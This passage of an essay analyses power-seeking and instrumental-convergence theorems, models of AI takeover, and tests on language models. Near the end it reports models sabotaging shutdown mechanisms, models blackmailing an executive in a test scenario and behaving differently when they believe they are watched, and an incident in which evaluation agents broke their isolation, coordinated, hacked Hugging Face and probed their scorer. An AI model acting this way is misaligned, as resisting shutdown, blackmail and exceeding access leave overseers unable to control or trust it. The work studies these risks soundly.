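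Each part of this conjecture goes beyond the proofs. Resources don't appear in the model. The theorem about long-run averages holds in the limit where γ equals 1, and only part of it carries over to values just below 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at 1 also does so at values close to 1. But Turner and colleagues leave to future work how the actions most goals favour at 1 relate to those they favour just below it.

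The biggest gap is that the model doesn't measure what other agents lose. It has one reward function and one POWER calculation, both for the agent itself.

Turner and colleagues say they "do not yet formally understand" whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. They cite earlier experiments with empowerment, an older measure based on how much an agent's actions affect what it observes. In a game between an agent and a human, an agent that minimised the human's empowerment behaved like an adversary, while agents that maximised it were helpful. This is evidence that disempowering people would be bad for them, but not that an agent with some other goal would choose to do it, because the researchers had made the human's empowerment the agent's objective.

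### Three claims of rising strength

Thorstad asks what a theorem would have to establish before it supported a prediction of catastrophe. He distinguishes three claims:

- *Goal Realization:* Some means would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit:* A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those means.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:* A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with catastrophic results.

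Suppose an AI system runs a city's water supply. More electricity would help it achieve almost any goal it might have there, so Goal Realization is easy to accept. The system might well buy more, as Goal Pursuit predicts. But we would need a separate argument to show that the system would cut off the hospitals to get more electricity, let alone disempower everyone.

The argument Thorstad criticises depends on the strongest claim. It comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who argues that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. He expects agents with bad goals to be much easier to build than agents with good ones, but still attractive to use. Some will seek power over people, and the problem will grow until humanity has lost control altogether. A tendency to pursue a modest amount of power wouldn't be enough to support that conclusion.

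### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting", or proving something other than what the argument needs. He thinks their results most naturally support a claim he calls Shutdown Avoidance, that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity is likely to resist attempts to switch it off. This would answer a critic who says we could just switch off a dangerous machine. But it assumes the machine is already trying to disempower humanity, so it can't explain why a machine would try.

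Thorstad considers two ways to fill the gap. One is to argue that an agent can best keep its options open by taking as many resources as possible, partly so that people can't use them to remove its options. Drawing on Gallow, he answers that disempowering people could also remove options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. And an agent could value its options, as people do, without being willing to cause a catastrophe to preserve them.

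POWER measures only how well placed an agent is to achieve goals, and an agent might want to be well placed for a purpose such as saving whales. So even if the theorems show agents seeking power, they don't show that those agents would take it from people.

A defender can reply that Thorstad states Shutdown Avoidance too narrowly. The shutdown theorem covers most variants of every reward function, including reward functions that have nothing to do with people. Bostrom's machine, whose only goal is to calculate pi, would have a reason to take its off switch away from people, so avoiding shutdown would bring it into conflict with them even though it never set out to disempower anybody.

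Thorstad accepts part of this. He says that the theorems would support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if agents saw the full disempowerment of humanity as necessary for preventing shutdown. In fact, a maximiser could try it even if it weren't necessary. Here is an illustration of our own. Suppose that finishing its task is worth 1 to a machine and being off is worth 0. If it leaves people in control, they will switch it off with probability s. If it tries to take control, it fails with probability q and ends up switched off. It also loses c, the value it places on not harming people in the attempt. It will try if 1 − q − c is greater than 1 − s, which means

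$$q + c < s$$

A machine that people have a 1% chance of switching off will try to take control when its chance of failure is below 1%, if it gives no weight to harming them. It will never try if it counts that harm as 0.01 or more.

So for any s above zero, a maximiser will try to take power from people if failure is unlikely enough and it cares little enough about them. But the theorems don't determine s, the chance of failure, or how much the machine cares about people. The machine may also have gentler ways to reduce s, such as making itself useful or explaining what it is doing.

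Thorstad's objection is mostly about c. He thinks the argument works only if agents give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or care about something else so much that it outweighs any harm to people. The reply therefore refutes his charge that shutdown avoidance matters only after an agent has decided to disempower people. But it doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because that depends on what agents value and how easily they could win.

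### When power is rivalrous

Power is rivalrous when one agent can have more of it only if another has less. Tarsney points out that power in his sense, the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, isn't always rivalrous. Suppose some friends are ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any one suggested something else, the others would go along with it. Each can bring about any order with certainty, so they all have absolute power over the pizza.

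This is possible because Tarsney measures what each friend could do given how the others would actually respond. It wouldn't be possible if one friend insisted on olives and another insisted on none. Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, because I can get my way only if you can't stop me.

We can make this exact by asking what I can guarantee no matter what you do. If I can guarantee at least a 90% probability of olives on the pizza, you can't raise the probability of a pizza without olives above 10%. Increasing what I can guarantee lowers the most you can achieve against me.

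Power is rivalrous only when people's different aims depend on the same thing, such as a shared pizza, a piece of land or an off switch. If each friend orders a separate pizza, they can all get what they want. Tarsney leaves it to future work to identify when disempowering others is useful for most goals.

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout, 2021) studies this question by measuring power in games, where the outcome depends on what every player does. The username midco belongs to Jacob Stavrianos, who did the work as a research project with Turner as his mentor.

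The clearest case of rivalry is a constant-sum game, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins a prize worth 1 if the coins match, and player 2 wins it if they don't. We can measure each player's power by the best average payoff it could get, given what the other player is doing:

| What the players do | Best for player 1 | Best for player 2 | Total |
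|---|---|---|---|
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Player 1 always shows heads, player 2 chooses at random | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Both choose at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The total is never below 1, because the players' actual payoffs add up to 1 and neither player's best payoff can be lower than its actual one. It is exactly 1 only when neither player could do better by changing its strategy, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

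Both players can therefore have a lot of power while they play predictably. Once they play well, they can only divide the prize, so more power for one means less for the other. Similarly, the friends ordering pizza keep their power because each can count on the others to give way.

Few real situations are this competitive. Trade can leave both sides better off, and most people's goals are neither identical nor directly opposed to their neighbours'. It is harder to say what happens between agents whose goals are unrelated.

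### Two agents in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied this case by simulation. Edouard Harris is a co-founder of Gladstone AI, where he did the work. One agent in the simulation stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI, and they move around a maze with 31 cells. The experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers draw random goals for the two agents. For each agent, every pair of positions in the maze gets its own reward between 0 and 1, independent of the other agent's rewards.
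2. The human agent learns the best policy for its goal while the AI agent moves at random.
3. The researchers freeze the human agent's policy, and the AI agent learns the best policy against it. This order represents the assumption that a powerful AI would learn much faster than people do.
4. They repeat this for many pairs of goals and calculate each agent's average success from every pair of positions, which gives a version of POWER for two agents.

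There are 31 × 31 = 961 pairs of positions. Harris and simonsdsuo calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all the pairs for each version of the experiment. A correlation of 1 would mean that the agents' POWER rises and falls together perfectly, and −1 would mean that one agent's POWER always rises as the other's falls. They also ran a version in which the agents can't occupy the same cell, which leaves 930 pairs.

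| Agents | Can share a cell | Can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Farsighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative. Although the agents' goals are unrelated, positions that are good for one tend to be bad for the other. Harris and simonsdsuo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

In one example, two short-sighted agents can share a cell. The human agent has a POWER of 0.680 when the AI agent is next to it in a corridor, and 0.653 when the AI agent is at a junction, where the AI agent has more ways to move. If the agents can't share a cell, the order reverses. The human agent's POWER is then 0.640 for the corridor and 0.651 for the junction, because an AI agent in the corridor now blocks its way. Being close together reduces both agents' POWER, so they have a common interest in keeping apart, which makes the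 correlation less negative.

For farsighted agents, the same rule makes the conflict worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor where an AI agent in the right position can trap the human agent. The AI agent's POWER is highest in exactly those positions, and the human agent's is relatively low there. As Harris and simonsdsuo increased γ, signs of this trap appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9.

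This is the best evidence so far for the 2021 conjecture, since the AI agent gains by restricting the human agent even though their goals are unrelated. But the design of the experiment makes conflict likely, because each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions. If it depended only on the agent's own cell, and the agents could share cells, neither could affect the other, and the correlation across the 961 pairs would be exactly zero.

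The human agent also can't adapt, because it keeps following the policy it learned while the AI agent was moving at random. A person who kept getting trapped in a corridor would stop going there. And, as in the college example, high POWER in the trapping positions doesn't show that most goals lead the AI agent to them.

Harris describes the findings as anecdotal examples from hundreds of experiments, not a systematic study. In early tests, the AI agent's behaviour during the human agent's training affected the results fairly strongly. The findings also give some reason for optimism, because the agents' POWER agreed more when their goals were more similar, and agreed perfectly when their goals were identical.

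### Absolute power

The AI agent in the maze has a large advantage from the start, and Tarsney argues that the formal results are most informative about agents in this kind of position. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. No position is worth more to an expected-utility maximiser, whatever its goal. Nearly absolute power is worth almost as much, because a small change in the available lotteries changes their expected utility only slightly. So it matters less that many other positions can't be ranked.

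How much risk an agent will accept also depends on how much it could gain. Suppose absolute power would secure an agent's best outcome, which it values at 10, while its present position is worth 5 and a failed attempt would leave it with 0. It will try for absolute power if the risk of failure is below 50%. In the earlier example of a modest gain in power, from 5 to 5.5, the limit was about 9%. But if its present position is already worth 9, it will try for absolute power only when the risk is below 10%. Tarsney likewise says that absolute power will tempt most maximisers unless they can expect to do very well without it or seeking it would require them to give up too much.

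If AI agents are among many agents who limit one another, as people mostly do today, Tarsney thinks the formal results may be of relatively little use for predicting what they will do. If the agents' aims conflict, at most one can be sure of getting its way, and each has only a small chance of being that one. Most of their choices will be between limited kinds of power that help with some goals and not others. So the worry about catastrophe depends heavily on whether one agent, or a group acting together, could get far enough ahead of everyone else.

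One agent can have absolute power while others still have some, as the pizza example shows. But if an agent could bring about any outcome no matter what people did, people could get their way only with its permission. Tarsney mentions several reasons to think this would be a catastrophe. Losing control might be catastrophic in itself, even if the agent treated people well. The agent might have a terrible final goal, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Or it might decide that the safest way to keep its power was to kill or enslave anyone who could threaten it.

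## Do the results carry over to trained AI systems?

The proofs about optimal agents work by moving the best outcome from a small set of options into a larger one, where the agent's choice follows it. Turner and Tadepalli noticed that the proof only requires that changing the agent's settings can redirect its choice, whether or not the choice is a good one. The agent therefore doesn't have to always find the best option, which no trained AI system does.

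That removes one obstacle to applying the theorems to trained systems. A harder one is that training doesn't produce goals by shuffling values at random.

### Redirecting a choice without optimising

Turner and Tadepalli call the agent's settings parameters. A parameter θ might be a utility function, the rewards that engineers use in training, or a number that has nothing to do with goals. Write $f(A\mid\theta)$ for the probability that the agent ends up with an outcome in A. The decision procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if there is a reshuffling φ such that, for every θ,

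$$f(A\mid\theta) > f(B\mid\theta) \quad\text{implies}\quad f(B\mid\varphi\theta) > f(A\mid\varphi\theta)$$

Suppose there are n ways to reshuffle a parameter, each of which makes the agent favour B whenever it had favoured A. Suppose also that these reshufflings always produce different parameters, and that the modeller counts all those parameters as possible. Then, among the variants of any parameter, at least n times as many make the agent favour B as make it favour A. The proof uses the same counting argument as the proof for maximisers.

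One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples involves no goal. A program receives a number from 1 to 6, sends Pac-Man into the ghost if the number is 1, and otherwise sends him to the fruit. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers redirects him away from the ghost, and he survives under five of the six numbers. A program that always picks the ghost is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

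The results also cover an agent that tries to get the *worst* outcome. In the six-row table, shutting down has the lowest value in only two rows, so a perfect minimiser stays on in the other four.

More generally, the result holds for any rule in which the chance of choosing an option depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. This includes agents that usually pick better options but sometimes pick worse ones, and agents that look at a few random options and take the best. The larger set must still contain n copies of the smaller one, and the swaps must leave the full set of options unchanged.

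### An agent that settles for good enough

Turner and Tadepalli test whether an agent would be safer if it stopped at "good enough". They use a satisficer that picks at random among all the options whose expected utility reaches a threshold.

With the values 10, 5 and 0 again and a threshold of 3, the outcomes worth 10 and 5 are acceptable. In the two of six variants where shutting down is worth 0, both acceptable outcomes require staying on, so the agent stays on. In the other four, shutting down is one of the two acceptable outcomes, so the agent is effectively as likely to shut down as to stay on.

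| Threshold | Variants favouring staying on | Ties | Variants favouring shutdown | Average chance of staying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |

Turner and Tadepalli write in the caption to their version of the middle row that two thirds of the variants strictly favour survival, but by their own numbers one third do and the rest are tied. The theorem still holds, because it only requires at least twice as many variants to favour survival as favour shutdown, and here two favour survival and none favour shutdown. The average chance of staying on is two thirds in every row because the rule treats all outcomes alike and two of the three involve staying on.

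This result depends on the satisficer choosing at random among acceptable options, whereas many people who settle for good enough take the first acceptable option they find. Suppose an agent considers shutting down first and does so if it is worth at least 3 (this example is ours, not Turner and Tadepalli's). It shuts down in four of the six variants. The theorem no longer applies, because the agent's choice depends on which option is shutdown as well as on how much each option is worth. Making an agent less ambitious doesn't stop it from staying on in most variants, but building it to check the safe option first can.

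Choosing a random outcome is also very different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. In Pac-Man, a player that presses random buttons soon runs into a ghost, whereas one that picks a random outcome and knows how to reach it usually has to survive first.

### Training as the thing that chooses

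Turner and Tadepalli treat a whole training process as the decision procedure, which takes a reward function from engineers and produces a trained policy. Retargetability is a property of the training, while power-seeking is a property of the resulting policy. The counting argument applies even if the policy is far from optimal, as long as swapping the rewards for two outcomes also changes which of them the trained policy brings about.

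Whether this happens depends on how good the training is. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an early deep-learning method called DQN never learns to leave the first room. It never collects the rewards beyond that room, so changing them can't affect what it learns. Suppose a better method can explore three more rooms but stays in the first because a key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere. Swapping the two rewards would make it leave to get the sword. Go-Explore, a method that stores promising places and returns to them, can probably be redirected towards many more outcomes.

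From this, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they become more impressive, since people want methods that can teach many different tasks. By the same reasoning, they say the agents of 2022 were harmless because those agents could not learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to resist their designers. If advanced training also gives systems internal goals that vary with the reward, most reward settings would eventually produce systems that seek power.

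They label this last step as speculation, and it needs its own evidence. Someone would have to show that swapping rewards redirects a real training process across the outcomes that matter, such as accepting or resisting shutdown. Redirecting an agent from a key to a sword doesn't show that. They also mention cases where the result applies but isn't worrying. For example, if a robot is mapping the countryside for us, we would want it to avoid being switched off by accident.

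### Goals that fit the training

A count over all reward functions includes many that training would have ruled out. Krakovna and Kramar therefore count only those in the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in training were optimal.

Many different goals can fit an agent's behavior in training. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The agent's behavior fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran to the end instead of going to the coin.

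Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a situation unlike any in its training. One action always leads to a shutdown state that the agent has never visited. The others lead to more unfamiliar states, including some *recurrent* ones, which the agent can keep returning to. Whichever action it takes, the agent cannot get back to any state it saw in training.

The proof swaps the reward for shutdown, $r_{\text{off}}$, with the reward for one recurrent state, $r_{\text{on}}$. The agent collects the shutdown reward once. It can collect the other reward repeatedly, and V is the number of visits after discounting. If shutting down is best, then

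$$r_{\text{off}} \geq V \times r_{\text{on}}$$

Swapping the rewards makes shutting down worth only $r_{\text{on}}$ and staying on worth at least $V \times r_{\text{off}}$, so staying on is better as long as V is greater than 1. With n recurrent states there are n such swaps, so at least n/(n+1) of the variants favour avoiding shutdown, apart from ties. With 16 such states, that is about 94%.

More states meet the condition on V when the agent is farsighted. Suppose the agent can stay in a state permanently once it gets there. With a discount rate of 0.5, the state meets the condition only if the agent can reach it in one step. The limit rises to 22 steps with a rate of 0.9 and 459 steps with 0.99.

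If the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, staying on is optimal for even more goals. Suppose the only alternative to shutdown is one recurrent state a step away, the discount rate is 0.9, and the two rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then optimal only if its reward is at least ten times the other state's, which is true of 5% of goals. If the agent kept collecting the shutdown reward at every step, as in the models of Turner and colleagues, shutdown would be optimal for 50% of goals.

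The proof also relies on the claim that reshuffling rewards among unseen states always produces another training-compatible goal. Krakovna and Kramar argue that it does because those rewards played no part in training. This is right if the agent couldn't have reached the unseen states during training. But suppose it could have opened a side door and never did. A goal that puts a huge reward behind the door doesn't fit that behaviour, so some reshuffled goals shouldn't count as compatible. The theorem therefore needs either a further assumption about which states were reachable in training or a looser definition of "compatible".

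The most important assumption is that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. Krakovna and Kramar list this among their simplifications and ask for research into how likely it is to hold. CoinRun gives good reason to doubt it. When the coin moved, the agent kept heading for the end of the level rather than chasing some arbitrary arrangement of pixels. That goal was wrong, but it was simple and predictable from how the agent had learned. If training drew uniformly from all compatible goals, such simple, predictable mistakes would be very rare.

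### Turner's change of mind

Turner came to think he had misunderstood what reward does. In the common methods he had in mind, training makes actions that led to high reward more likely and others less likely. Reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network. The trained system needn't represent the reward or pursue it, just as the CoinRun agent didn't pursue the coin.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* includes this warning in a footnote. Turner later added a stronger one to the top of his 2021 post on observation histories, calling it a misconception to treat reward functions as goals and saying that this can seriously damage one's understanding of AI. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* restates his view more cautiously, saying that a policy trained with current reinforcement learning doesn't *necessarily* act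 to maximise the reward function. This narrower claim allows that some systems do learn to pursue reward, but it still means that "most reward functions favour survival" doesn't imply "most trained agents will seek it".

Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, went further, writing that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" into proving power-seeking theorems because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward-maximisers. In a footnote, he called himself an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments" and gave his two main papers as examples.

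Turner's essay criticizes a different counting argument, about "schemers", AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals while pretending to be well behaved. Its supporters say schemers could have many different goals and still do well in training, while honest systems need fairly specific ones, so training will probably produce a schemer. Turner quotes a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who apply the same reasoning to a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. For each pair of numbers the network hasn't seen, there are nearly 20,000 possible sums and only one is correct, so almost every function that fits the training examples gets almost all the new sums wrong. By this reasoning the network should fail to learn addition, but real networks do learn it.

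This is a serious problem for Krakovna and Kramar's uniform draw, which counts the goals that fit the training data in much the same way. It applies less directly to the retargetability theorem, which counts rewards that engineers could put in and takes the behaviour of the training process as given. But someone still has to show that real training is retargetable in the way the theorem requires, and that the rewards people are likely to choose resemble the variants it counts.

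Turner hasn't withdrawn the mathematics. In a later comment on an old exchange, he conceded that he had been very wrong to defend the study of optimal policies, but added that the theorems have interesting implications for an agent that plans with an internal utility function. He was still worried about people building agents out of AI models and giving them large projects. When a reader asked about training systems for a very long time on rich tasks until they learned to pursue outcomes in general, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might well produce it.

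### Could the agent easily have had other goals?

Thorstad makes a related objection that doesn't rely on the details of machine learning. An agent acts on the values it has, not on reshuffled versions of them, so those versions matter only as evidence of how the agent might easily have turned out.

Thorstad uses himself as an example. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a variant of Thorstad who thinks robbery is mildly good and helping is terrible. This is a legitimate variant, and perhaps some people have values like it, but Thorstad was never likely to. If blackmail and murder are added as options, three quarters of the variants make some crime the best choice, but Thorstad is no more likely to become a criminal.

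He thinks the same is true of a superintelligent agent, whose training and ability to learn morality could be far from perfect and still lead it to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

Training-compatible goals offer a partial reply. Krakovna and Kramar would agree that training can rule out robbery in the situations it covers. They claim only that training leaves the agent's values open in entirely new situations. So the disagreement is about whether good behaviour learned in familiar situations generalises to unfamiliar ones.

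We can put rough numbers on this. Suppose that with probability q the agent carries over the values its designers intended, which would lead it to accept shutdown, and that otherwise its values for new states are a random reshuffle. The chance that it resists is

$$(1-q) \times \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With q at 0.9 and 16 recurrent states, this is about 9.4%. Increasing the number of states from one to infinity only raises the result from 5% to 10%, while lowering q from 0.9 to 0.5 raises it from 9.4% to 47%. The result depends almost entirely on q, but the theorem supplies only the fraction on the right.

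Thorstad is optimistic about q for language models. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also points out that many examples of goals going wrong in new settings, like CoinRun, come from very simple systems. These are fair reasons to doubt that a language model would make the CoinRun agent's mistake. But the cancer test shows only that the model can recognise an outrageous plan when someone describes it. It could act quite differently in the middle of a long task.

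### Tests on language models

Researchers have tested whether trained models resist being switched off when shutdown would stop them from finishing a task. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, of the research group Palisade, gave models a series of easy maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they went on. Several models interfered with the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish, sometimes even when their instructions explicitly told them not to. In some versions of the experiment, models did this in up to 97% of runs. The rate varied considerably with the wording of the instruction and where it appeared.

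In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that this was self-preservation and argued that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly that allowing the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared, and the same change worked on two OpenAI models.

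That criticism counts strongly against the idea that these models want to survive, but instrumental convergence does not require that they do. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish its maths problems behaves much like Omohundro's chess robot. The criticism does show that a clear instruction was enough to change the models' behaviour, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that training carries over.

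Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic. Each model managed email for a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs. The scenario was contrived to give the models convenient leverage and few other options, and Anthropic reported no evidence of such behaviour in real use. The models may also have noticed that the scenario was contrived. When the researchers asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested.

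Neither study drew the models' goals at random, and both used scenarios designed to encourage resistance. Their percentages measure how often particular models resisted in those scenarios, so you can't compare them with the n/(n+1) in a theorem.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, without any scripted temptation of this kind, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation got around their access limits and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the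 evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

The agents gained access and information that nobody had given them, apparently because it would help with something else, which resembles instrumental convergence. The case is fairly narrow, though. Learning how a scorer works is useful to an agent that cares about its score, but METR's finding doesn't show that the agents wanted power for general use. Earlier training may also have rewarded them for investigating how they were scored, in which case they may have been repeating a habit rather than working out a new means to an end.

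Whichever explanation is right, the incident can't confirm a theorem about permuted goals. The theorem compares all the variants of a goal, and these agents came from one company's training. The 700 attackers also weren't 700 independent draws from the space of goals, since they faced the same evaluation and messaged each other. Even if every agent had stayed within its limits, that wouldn't have refuted the theorem, because the theorem does not specify which goals real systems will have. Tarsney similarly distinguishes whether a convergence result is true from how much it lets us predict about future AI agents.

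In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli could say that trained agents were not dangerous because they were unable to learn complicated plans against their designers' wishes. The incident weakens that reassurance, since agents that can coordinate a break-in at another company have at least some of that ability. Whether they use it therefore depends much more on the goals they learned in training.
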